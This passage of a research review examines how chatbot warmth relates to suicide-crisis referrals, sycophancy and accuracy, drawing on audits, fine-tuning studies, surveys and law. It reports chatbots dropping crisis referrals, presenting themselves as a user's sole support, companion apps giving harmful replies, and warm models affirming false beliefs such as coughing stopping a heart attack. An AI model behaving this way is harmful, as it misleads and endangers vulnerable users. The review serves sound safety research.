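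Nepal and colleagues compare the chatbots' replies with gatekeeper training, which teaches laypeople such as teachers to raise the subject of suicide openly, persuade the person to get help, and connect them with it. Persuading someone includes finding out what is stopping them. None of the chatbots was persistent, attentive to safety, open about its limits and curious about barriers to getting help all at once.

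The researchers used the models without a system prompt. Companies may add instructions or separate safety systems to their apps, so app users could get different replies.

### Does being the user's support make a chatbot give up?

Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support. The rank correlation between how long they kept recommending help and how often they presented themselves this way was -0.80, where -1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly opposite. The three most persistent chatbots rarely described themselves as the user's support, while the least persistent one did so in most of its replies after the user declined a referral.

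If a chatbot dropped the referral immediately, most of its replies in this phase were the ones in which it did so. Nepal and colleagues therefore compared all the chatbots using only their replies to the first refusal, and the correlation was still -0.74.

The researchers counted replies that presented the chatbot as the support the user currently had, or that contrasted talking to it with how hard it is to talk to people. They didn't measure warmth, so the results don't show that warmth makes chatbots abandon referrals. "We can keep talking" did not count, and a sentence such as "I'm so sorry you're carrying this" wouldn't count by itself. A kind reply that presented a friend or a counselor as the person's main support would score low on this measure.

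Another problem is that the sample has only 17 chatbots, 12 of them from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Models from the same company share data and training methods, so they provide less independent evidence than unrelated ones would. All four Claude models were among the least persistent, and two Gemini models were among the three most persistent. Some other difference between the companies' models could therefore produce much of the same pattern.

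One such difference is how readily a model goes along with the user. The simulated user asked to keep talking to the chatbot and called it "the only one I can actually talk to." A model that tends to agree would accept this role and drop the referral out of agreement rather than friendliness. The two measures may also be linked more directly, since a reply without a referral has to contain something else, and "I'm here" is an obvious choice.

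These results are somewhat uncertain because they depend on which language model coded the replies. In a sample of 200 replies, the study's model coded 35% as containing this kind of self-presentation, while another model did so for 14.5% of the replies it could code. The two models' rankings of the chatbots correlated only moderately (0.51).

GPT-5.6 Luna offered to keep talking in 95% of its replies and still urged outside help in almost all of them, which counts against a simple trade-off between the two. To isolate the effect of warmth, researchers would have to change only the warmth of a single model and run the same script on each version.

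### Companion apps that listen but don't refer

If a friendly manner made chatbots refer users less often, the effect should be easiest to see in companion apps. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared such apps with general chatbots. The researchers were from a Singapore government agency and FAR.AI, a research organization. They tested Replika and three Character.AI characters (a best friend, a therapist and a "Bully Cheerleader"), along with Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

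A language model played six people in distress, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, who were either having suicidal thoughts or, at a later stage, planning to act. Each of the 960 conversations had 20 turns, and another language model, GPT-5.4, labeled helpful and harmful behavior in every reply. The rates of listening and encouragement in the table come from the stage of suicidal thoughts.

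| | Companion apps | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a crisis referral, suicidal thoughts | 5.4% | 82.9% |
| Conversations with a crisis referral, planning | 17.9% | 96.7% |
| Nonjudgmental listening, times per conversation | 6.83 | 11.32 |
| Encouragement to connect with other people, times per conversation | 0.69 | 3.58 |
| Harmful behaviors per conversation, both stages | 15.1 | 5.0 |

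The companion apps listened supportively about seven times per conversation but hardly ever referred the user to help. More than four in five conversations at the planning stage contained no crisis referral. A user could easily take the supportive listening as a sign of good care and miss the lack of a referral.

However, the general chatbots listened supportively and gave referrals more often than the companions, whose rate of listening was only 60% as high, so the figures are not evidence that supportive listening displaces referrals. Companion apps also differ from general chatbots in their underlying models, instructions and commercial aims, so differences in their behavior can't be attributed to warmth alone.

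The three Character.AI characters ran on the same model, so comparing them gives a rough check on the effect of persona. At least five harmful behaviors appeared in 85% of conversations with the best friend, 87% with the bully and 93% with the therapist. The friendly character was about as dangerous as the hostile one, which suggests the main problem lay in the model or the product. But the characters differed in more than friendliness, and Liao and colleagues didn't report referral rates for each.

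Recognizing a crisis did not guarantee a good response either. Grok 4.3 fully recognized the risk in 85% of its conversations, yet 82.5% of them contained five or more harmful behaviors, compared with 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Sonnet 5 showed low persistence in the other audit, so a chatbot can stop repeating a referral after the user declines it and still cause much less harm than most of its competitors.

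Liao and colleagues did not script users to refuse referrals, so their results include cases where a chatbot never gave a referral, as well as any where it later dropped one. The simulated users also revealed their distress over a longer conversation, which may be why even the general chatbots missed some referrals, while every chatbot in the scripted audit gave one. Six experts reviewed the definitions that GPT-5.4 applied, but only that model labeled the conversations. It may have rated GPT-5.5, from the same company, too favorably, or detected harm more readily when the user spoke openly about a plan. Neither bias could plausibly explain a gap as wide as 5% versus 83%.

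### What users want in a crisis

Both audits used simulated people, so they couldn't show what real users would have liked to hear. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 US adults who had recently had mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. About half had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 71% were already in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both.

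Participants rated the importance of seven qualities in a chatbot's replies on a scale from 1 to 5. Honesty about uncertainty and limitations came first (4.46), and respectful pushback scored 4.21. Emotional warmth came last, but participants still rated it highly (3.99). People who had more often received warm replies reported better outcomes, while those who had encountered more sycophancy reported worse ones.

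The low ratings for Naveed and Fain's objective persona suggest that people can sincerely rank honesty first and still dislike an honest answer when they get one.

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rank six possible responses to a person who says they are thinking of suicide and partly want to act. The favorite was to acknowledge the person and then show standard crisis resources, ahead of showing the resources immediately. Participants disagreed most about immediately connecting the person to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last, compared with about 17% for each if the rankings were random.

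Participants at greater risk had a weaker preference for escalation. The researchers divided the six responses into three that offered resources or a handover to a person and three that continued the conversation, then subtracted the first group's average rank from the second's. A score of +3 meant that a participant ranked the three resource responses highest, and -3 meant the reverse. The average was +1.30 for participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 for those who had had such thoughts, and +0.07 for those with two or more markers of risk. These results suggest that a developer who asked mainly low-risk users about crisis features would overestimate how welcome a handover is. They don't show that the participants at highest risk rejected outside help, since that group was almost indifferent on average.

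Past experience could explain some of this difference. Someone who has been through a crisis may already have called a helpline and found it useless, or may know what happens after telling a professional. About one in five participants had turned to AI because they feared the consequences of telling a professional. One wrote, "Nobody would be available to watch my husband with Alzheimer's if I get admitted." Repeating a phone number doesn't address that problem, but a chatbot that asked about barriers could at least help the user think about who might look after him.

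The most common reason for choosing AI over a person was not wanting to burden or worry anyone (62%), compared with 31% for being unable to afford professional support. A chatbot that presents itself as the user's support satisfies this wish, because nobody has to worry. But it may also leave the user believing they would be a burden, because they never find out whether a friend would have been glad to help.

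### What people do after the conversation

Survey participants strongly approved of chatbots suggesting professional or crisis support. But the researchers detected no clear association between how often a participant's chatbot had made this suggestion and whether the participant reported contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no association; 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86).

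Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were more clearly linked to action. They were associated with about twice the odds of contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00, 1.34 to 3.49). But people who have someone to turn to may be more likely both to receive this suggestion and to follow it, and participants were recalling conversations from the past year. The result can't establish that such suggestions work, but it is a reason to test them in a trial.

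An earlier study, *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), found a similar contrast between helplines and other kinds of help. It drew on written accounts from 53 people who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis and interviews with 16 clinicians and advocates. None of the 53 reported contacting a helpline afterward, even when the chatbot had repeatedly told them to. One person "kept getting frustrated because it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline," then went to sleep.

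Yet 60% said they had taken some positive step after the conversation. About 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to someone they knew and 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested. Counting only helpline calls would have shown no uptake, although more than a third of these people reached another person.

The accounts can't show that the chatbots caused these steps. Most participants were satisfied with their chatbot and were recruited through a mental health organization's website and newsletter, so they may have been unusually ready to seek help. Only four said they had been actively suicidal, and many of the others may not have thought they needed a helpline. The finding still makes Gemini 3.7 Flash's behavior seem less attractive, because real people may close the chat long before the tenth referral.

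Ajmani and colleagues propose that a chatbot should act as a bridge, helping the user prepare to contact someone instead of only telling them to. One advocate suggested that the chatbot ask whether the user has somewhere to go or someone to see the next day. Varadarajan and colleagues similarly suggest helping users draft a short message to someone they consider safe. When a user declines a referral, both ideas give the chatbot a useful alternative to repeating it or dropping the subject. They also suit a warm persona, because the chatbot shows kindness by making the next step easier. Neither team tested these ideas, which are unsuitable for emergencies.

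### What California requires

California has regulated the initial referral since January 2026, under a law reproduced in AGORA's collection of AI legislation as *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025). A company may let a companion chatbot talk to users only if the company maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The company must publish details of the protocol on its website. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

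The law defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. Customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants are exempt. A general-purpose chatbot that remembers its users could plausibly meet the definition even if its developer doesn't market it as a companion.

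Once a user declines a referral, the law does not require the chatbot to ask about immediate danger or barriers to getting help, suggest contacting a friend instead, or return to the subject later. A chatbot can show the hotline number once, accept "no thanks," and never mention help again without breaching the duty to refer. All 17 chatbots in the audit by Nepal and colleagues gave the kind of referral the law describes, so the duty does not distinguish the most persistent of them from the least.

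There is a case for leaving this open, because researchers don't yet know which response to a refusal gets more people to accept help, and a legal duty to repeat the referral might produce the same replies that frustrated the user who went to sleep. But the law's reporting rules won't do much to show which response works. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. A high number could mean that many users were in crisis, that the company was good at detecting them, or that its chatbot repeated the referral. The count also won't show how many people contacted a service, which taps on the helpline link would measure better.

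A second law, which the governor signed in September 2026, goes further for minors. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that companies must alert a minor's parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that companies must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone.

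A parental alert doesn't depend on the teenager accepting a referral, so it could bring help to some who would refuse one. But a teenager who expects the chatbot to tell a parent may not mention suicidal thoughts at all, and then the chatbot would have no reason to offer a referral or send an alert. Some adults in the survey turned to AI because they feared what a professional might do, and teenagers may fear an alert in the same way, though the survey included nobody under 18.

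## Language models trained to be warm: what happens to their corrections and refusals

The audits of crisis conversations compared finished products that differ in many ways besides warmth, so they couldn't isolate its effect. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) came closer by training five models to be warmer and comparing each with its original version. The warm models made more mistakes and agreed more often with users' false beliefs, but they refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

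### How the researchers made the models warmer

The researchers began with about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated to a public collection. They filtered out unsuitable material, sorted the rest into types such as factual questions, advice and refusals, and sampled equally from each type. This left 1,617 conversations with 3,667 chatbot replies. They included refusals so that the training wouldn't teach the models to stop refusing.

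GPT-4o then rewrote each reply in a warmer style. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reproduces the instructions, which ask for messages "as if spoken by someone's closest and most supportive friend." GPT-4o had to validate the user's feelings and offer reassurance while preserving every fact. The new replies should therefore have differed from the old ones only in style, and the researchers checked a sample of 50.

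The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning, or further training on these example replies, on five models: Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o. They measured warmth by having GPT-2, a small older model, estimate how likely each reply was to follow words such as "My friend said" rather than "The stranger said." Human raters also found the trained models' replies warmer. Warmth rose quickly during the first two passes through the training data and then leveled off, so the researchers tested the versions from that point.

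The test questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The medical ones were exam questions reworded to sound like everyday messages about a brother or a daughter. The researchers asked each question alone and with an added sentence about the user's emotions, the user's relationship with the chatbot, or what was at stake. They also asked every version with and without a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers compared a sample of its marks with human judgments.

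### More mistakes, especially with sad users

The original models got between 4% and 35% of the plain questions wrong, depending on the subject. Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points for medicine, 8.4 for common misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for general knowledge. The table shows how this increase varied with what the user added to the question.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
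|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the chatbot | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a larger range, 10 to 30 percentage points, which presumably describes particular models and conditions. The university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), instead gives the increase as 10 to 30 percent more mistakes. That is a relative increase, and it understates the result on plain questions, where errors rose by about 60% on average. The averages in the table are safer to use.

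The gap between warm and original models widened by more than half when users were sad, but did not change significantly when they were angry or happy. This is worrying because someone who asks a chatbot about stopping an antidepressant is more likely than most users to be sad.

The original models also made more mistakes when a user stated a false belief, so warm training worsened an existing weakness. The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief. They also made mistakes when the user hadn't stated one. In one example from Rocher and colleagues, a user asks whether the Moon landings were real without expressing any doubt. The original model confirms that they were, and the warm one replies that there are "lots of differing opinions out there." The warm model may have been avoiding firm statements in general, not only those that contradict a user.

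### A sad user who is wrong about heart attacks

Suppose a user writes that they have felt down since their father's heart attack, asks whether coughing can stop one, and adds that they think it can. The original model might correct them and tell them what to do in an emergency: "No, coughing won't stop a heart attack. Call emergency services immediately."

A warm model might begin, "I'm so sorry you've been feeling down," which does no harm, but the advice that follows can be wrong. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a web page about the study, quotes a warm model's actual answer about coughing during a heart attack: "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!"

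The warm answer doesn't correct the belief that coughing stops heart attacks, and perhaps slightly reinforces it, though it doesn't quite make the claim itself. A person who holds this belief might lose several minutes before calling an ambulance. More attention or trust from the user can't help, because the model never gave the correction.

The reply could have been just as warm and still given the right advice: "I'm so sorry you've been feeling down. Coughing can't stop a heart attack, though, so please call for help straight away." GPT-4o was instructed to combine warmth with accuracy when it rewrote the training replies, but the models trained on those replies often failed to do so.

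### Refusals were affected less than corrections

To test refusals, Ibrahim and colleagues used AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. GPT-4o also judged these replies, and the researchers compared 235 of its judgments with people's. The warm and original versions refused at similar rates, so warm training, which had weakened the models' corrections, left their refusals of openly harmful requests largely intact.

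The training data may explain part of the difference. About a sixth of the conversations came from the refusal category, so the models saw many examples of a friendly assistant saying no, but corrections had no category of their own. Refusing an openly harmful request also depends less on what the user believes, whereas a correction always contradicts the user. Developers train models specifically to refuse such requests, and a small amount of training on style may not undo this.

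Refusal rates on this test don't show how the models respond to less obviously harmful requests, such as a sad person asking for a day-by-day schedule for coming off an antidepressant. The researchers also added emotions to the four sets of questions but not to the harmful requests, so the test didn't measure how a user's emotions affect refusals. The rates also don't show whether a warm refusal is clear enough for the user to recognize.

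In a later study, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) also found a small effect on refusals. They trained three models with about 8 billion parameters each on warm replies, and the share of safe responses to risky requests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. Training on the same conversations with their original wording changed that share by -6 to +3 points, so little of the decline seems specific to warmth.

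Cheung and Yang conclude instead that warm training makes models more likely to comply with harmful requests, but their figures are mixed. They applied the same warm rewriting to four small models and also tried "warm but firm" training, in which blunt and skeptical users get calm, friendly replies. The table shows how often each model appeared to comply.

| Model | Original | Warm training | Warm but firm training |
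|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 38.0% | 51.7% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7% | 56.3% | 27.7% |

Warm training increased apparent compliance with harmful requests in two models and reduced it in the other two. On a second set of such requests, it increased compliance in one model, reduced it in two and left one unchanged.

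The scoring method is also particularly unsuitable for warm replies. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained one of about 30 phrases, including "I'm sorry." It would have counted "I'm sorry you're dealing with this" followed by dangerous instructions as a refusal, and missed a gentle refusal that used none of those phrases. Warm training could therefore raise or lower the score without changing how often a model refuses. The result from Ibrahim and colleagues is more convincing because their judge assessed what the reply did.

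### Is warmth really the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model in unintended ways, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The mistakes therefore don't seem to come from a general loss of ability. Warm replies were also shorter (734 characters on average, against 877), but adjusting for length only reduced the gap in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

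Given the results on standard tests, a developer could also easily miss the problem. Something similar happened with the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and later withdrew. The software developer Simon Willison noted on his blog that OpenAI admitted its evaluations before the release had "generally looked good."

In the most informative check, the researchers trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o to be cold, using the same replies rewritten in a direct, concise and unemotional style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently below those of the warm models. Evidently, further training on these conversations doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate.

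This comparison has two weaknesses. Ordinary chatbot replies are probably closer to the cold style than to a best friend's, so the cold training may have changed the models less. The researchers also trained the cold version of GPT-4o more gently than the warm one, because the cold version's training was less stable.

Instructing the original models to be warm, with no extra training, also often lowered accuracy, but usually by less than warmth training did and not in every model or subject. When the user stated a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B. A developer who asks for warmth in a system prompt therefore runs some of the same risk.

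Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, asked 13 small models to play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. In nine of the models, the more agreeable characters agreed more often with users' opinions. But in most models, playing a character reduced agreement overall. Llama 3.1 8B agreed 36% of the time with no character and about 5% of the time, on average, with one. An agreeable character may therefore be more sycophantic than a blunt one but less sycophantic than the model's default. The prompts asked about opinions rather than facts, so agreement wasn't always a mistake.

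Shi and colleagues make the most direct challenge, arguing that Ibrahim and colleagues should have included a version trained on the same conversations with the replies unaltered. They built a larger collection of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained one version of each model on the original replies and another on the warm ones. The table shows the change in each model's score in percentage points, first with the original replies and then with the warm ones.

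| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | -9 / -9 | -9 / -6 | -3 / -2 |
| General knowledge | -2 / -6 | -5 / -9 | -14 / -5 |
| Medicine | -2 / -3 | -3 / -4 | -10 / -9 |

Training on the unaltered replies did about as much damage as training on warm ones. If this is also true of the models Ibrahim and colleagues used, some of the 7.4-point gap on plain questions comes from fine-tuning itself rather than the warm tone.

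There are reasons to doubt that all of it does. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations and only small models, which fine-tuning may damage more easily. Their comparison also used plain questions, while the largest effects in the earlier study appeared with sad users and false beliefs. Their sycophancy test couldn't make up for this, because the models already sided with the user more than 90% of the time before any extra training.

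Their next experiment is better evidence that warmth has a downside. They trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, using either a warm tone throughout or a tone suited to the task, such as firm for false claims and warm for emotional support. Scores on the three knowledge tests changed little in either case. But uniform warmth lowered all three models' scores on a test of honesty under pressure, by 23, 9 and 13 points. When the tone suited the task, those scores changed by -8, +20 and -6 points. According to the paper's title, empathy is not to blame, which fits the knowledge scores better than the honesty scores.

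Shi and colleagues also question the measure of warmth. When people judged which of two replies was more empathetic, the GPT-2 method agreed with them only 31% of the time, worse than guessing. Empathy is only one part of warmth, and Ibrahim and colleagues had confirmed with human raters that their models sounded warmer. But the method seems to give higher scores to chatty, familiar language, so Ibrahim and colleagues may have tested the effects of overfamiliarity more than those of kindness.

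In the newer study, emotional messages raised honesty scores in all six versions tested but never improved general knowledge answers. They also lowered the original Llama model's accuracy on medical reasoning from 43% to 29%, partly because the model sometimes gave emotional users crisis resources instead of answering the question. An upset person who asks whether a dose is safe needs the answer, even if a referral would also help.

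### Why a change of style might change the facts

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two explanations. First, people who want to seem kind often soften the truth or avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns from human writing may associate a friendly style with agreement. Fine-tuning the model to sound like a close friend would then also make it agree more, even if the training replies were accurate. Second, people who rate replies during training may prefer warmth to correctness.

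Evidence from other models favors the first explanation. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Before training on preference ratings, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed afterward. Training on the ratings increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. Ratings can still increase sycophancy in a particular case, as they probably did when OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, but they don't seem to be its main source.

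Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, doubt that sycophancy has much to do with approval. They found that models also change their answers in response to claims attributed to other sources, and that they defer to users even when no approval is at stake. On this view, models give too much weight to whatever the user asserts. If that is right, training a model to keep its answer when challenged could also make it ignore a user who correctly points out a mistake. However, this view doesn't explain why a warm model would cast doubt on the Moon landings when the user hadn't.

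A narrow set of training examples could make the problem worse. Few everyday chatbot conversations show a caring person telling someone that they are wrong about something important, so a model trained on these conversations sees many warm replies but few that also disagree. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest adding examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists.

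### Attempts to keep the warmth and lose the sycophancy

Cheung and Yang's "warm but firm" training is close to this idea. On the main test, it produced fewer apparent refusal failures than ordinary warm training in all four models, and the replies remained warmer than those of the original models. But two of the four still complied slightly more often than their original versions. GPT-4o's instructions for writing the new training replies also told it to refuse harmful requests when necessary and avoid sycophantic agreement, so the improvement may not come from the tone alone.

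Some of the successes are also poor refusals. In one, the model responds to a plainly harmful request by apologizing and claiming not to understand it. This is safer than complying, but it doesn't tell the user why the model won't help, and it invites them to explain the request further.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tried to separate the two traits inside a model. They used activation steering, which works as follows:

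1. Researchers record the model's internal activity on contrasting examples, such as sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers.
2. They subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction associated with the trait.
3. While the model is generating a reply, they push its activity along that direction or against it.

In Llama 2 7B, pushing against sycophancy lowered the sycophancy score from 85.0 to 46.0, but also lowered warmth from 61.5 to 26.5. Adding warmth at the same time raised it only to 30.0. The researchers then adjusted the directions for the two traits so that pushing along one no longer pushed along the other. This raised warmth to 43.0, with sycophancy at 51.5. The traits therefore overlap in this model but are partly separable. Adding warmth alone didn't increase sycophancy, but that score was already so high that it had little room to rise. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and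 newer models may represent these traits differently.

Rewarding empathy alone seems unlikely to help. In a preliminary experiment, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward one small model for empathetic replies. The model became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty declined.

In late 2025, Anthropic also tested its newer models by having them take over older conversations partway through. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 37% of them and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 in only 10%. The company linked these results to a trade-off between warmth and avoiding sycophancy. In 2026, Anthropic reported that new training data had halved the rate of sycophancy in relationship advice between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, with improvements on other subjects too. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models*,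 the company found sycophancy in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of the others. The drop in sycophancy doesn't show whether the replies stayed as warm.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, measured sycophancy and coldness in eight recent models. A simulated user talked to each model for five messages, pressing for a particular answer or sharing something personal. A language model then separately judged whether the replies were sycophantic and whether they were cold, for example because they ignored or distorted the user's feelings. With a standard system prompt, sycophancy was common and coldness was rare in all but one model. The researchers also tried a prompt that put accuracy first and another that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth.

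| Model and prompt | Sycophantic conversations | Cold conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, standard | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, both | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, both | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The combined prompt reduced sycophancy by about half or more in all four models that received it, without making them colder. A current model can be kind and still disagree much more often than it does by default. But the accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy further, so some trade-off remained. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the combined prompt with their own scoring rules in mind, which probably inflated its results.

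About 94% of the sycophantic failures identified in the study came after the first reply. A model may correct a user's belief about their medicine at first and then agree when the user insists, so a test that stops after one answer would miss most of these failures. However, the study changed the models' instructions rather than their training. Repeating the Oxford experiment on a 2026 model, with conversations that continue after the first correction, would show whether warm training still has the same harmful effect.

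## Whether people believe a warm chatbot more, when it is right and when it is wrong

A warm model's extra mistakes can harm users, and its correct answers can help them, only if users believe what it says. Researchers have mostly studied belief in correct and incorrect answers separately, using accurate chatbots to correct false beliefs and unreliable ones to measure overtrust.

### Corrections with and without rapport

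*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested the common view in psychology that facts hardly move conspiracy believers because they want to believe. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to those reasons with evidence against the theory, while others chatted about something unrelated. Discussing the theory reduced belief in it by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later.

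The main finding looks sound, although the published article contained errors. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the screening rules in the text did not match those in the analysis, and that a mistake in merging code had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers' corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, released in September 2026, covers 2,044 people in the main analyses and still shows a reduction in conspiracy beliefs of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

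The chatbot was also very polite and spent much of each conversation building rapport, which could have explained its success. But Rand told Nieman Lab in 2024 that it worked just as well when his team told it to drop the rapport and present the facts. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports the experiment, in which 1,290 US adults rated their belief in a conspiracy theory from 0 to 100 before and after a dialogue. The team changed one feature of the dialogue at a time. The average starting belief was 82.

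| Version of the dialogue | What changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Facts only | The chatbot had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Short | The replies were about half as long | 13.8 |
| Debate | Participants expected a debate with the chatbot | 11.9 |
| Open about its aim | Participants knew the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
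| No facts | The chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts did detectably worse than the full one. A language model rated the chatbot's opening messages for rapport, meaning how far they validated the participant, found shared values and attended to the feelings behind the belief. Its ratings were much lower for the facts-only version (by 1.42 standard deviations) and the short version (by 1.12) than for the full one. When GPT-4 had to be brief, it kept most of its evidence and cut the rapport-building, and it was not detectably less effective.

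The version without facts had as much rapport as the full version, and more stories and appeals to empathy. In 91% of the fact-free version's first messages, the chatbot asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. Kindness without an explanation evidently does little to change a belief of this kind, since about 6% of the participants who had leaned toward believing the theory ended up leaning against it, compared with 17% after the full version.

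However, rapport could still make a modest difference. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the full effect. The facts-only version could plausibly have produced anywhere from 3.7 points less belief change than the full dialogue to 4.9 points more, so removing rapport could have reduced the effect by about a third. Costello and colleagues also never tested more rapport than GPT-4 usually shows, and they paid participants to finish the conversation. A user at home can close the chat as soon as it becomes unpleasant, so a warm manner might help by keeping people reading.

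In a second experiment with 903 people, a single message tailored to the participant's belief reduced that belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 points for the full dialogue and 1.4 for a chat about an unrelated topic. One message leaves little room for building a relationship. The result is encouraging for corrections in ordinary chats, which often have to work in a single reply.

Warmth could still help by making people trust the chatbot. Across three experiments with 2,594 people, each additional point of trust in generative AI, on a seven-point scale, was associated with about 2.1 points more belief change. Even if trust caused all of this difference, a persona that raised trust by a full point would add only about two points of belief change. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 955 people, found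 that the dialogues were about as effective when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect does not depend on deference to a machine.

Research on people correcting one another has a similar result. In *Do the right thing*, Bode, Vraga and Tully (2020) showed participants a social media exchange in which other users corrected a misleading claim about raw milk. The corrections reduced false beliefs, with no detectable difference between uncivil, neutral and affirming tones. But the participants were onlookers. People have more reason to resist a rude correction when it is aimed at them, so the finding may not apply when a chatbot corrects a user's own belief.

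If a user thinks their antidepressant dose is too low for stopping to matter, these experiments suggest that the chatbot should mostly explain why stopping a low dose matters. A sympathetic sentence before the explanation probably does no harm. But the findings on beliefs such as a Moon landing conspiracy theory may not apply to a belief that justifies something the user badly wants to do right away, and none of the participants had to act on what they learned.

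### Wrong answers in a friendly voice

Detailed evidence can also persuade people of something false. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for right or wrong answers to questions about science, logic and probability. The models were more persuasive when arguing for right answers than for wrong ones, but only among participants who had been very confident in their own answers. This is another reason to test warmth with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong.

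In the experiment behind *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne asked each of 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates first showed that they could recognize themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared automatically. It was correct half the time (bottlenose dolphins) and otherwise a common mistake (Asian elephants). Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, search the web or consult another AI system, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

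Some participants used a neutral chatbot and others used a warm one. The warm chatbot's initial answers were the neutral answers rewritten to open with "Amazing question!", include emotional words and emojis in the middle, and end with an offer to explore the topic together. They therefore contained exactly as many mistakes as the neutral answers, unlike those of the warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so the comparison was between a very friendly manner and a fairly friendly one.

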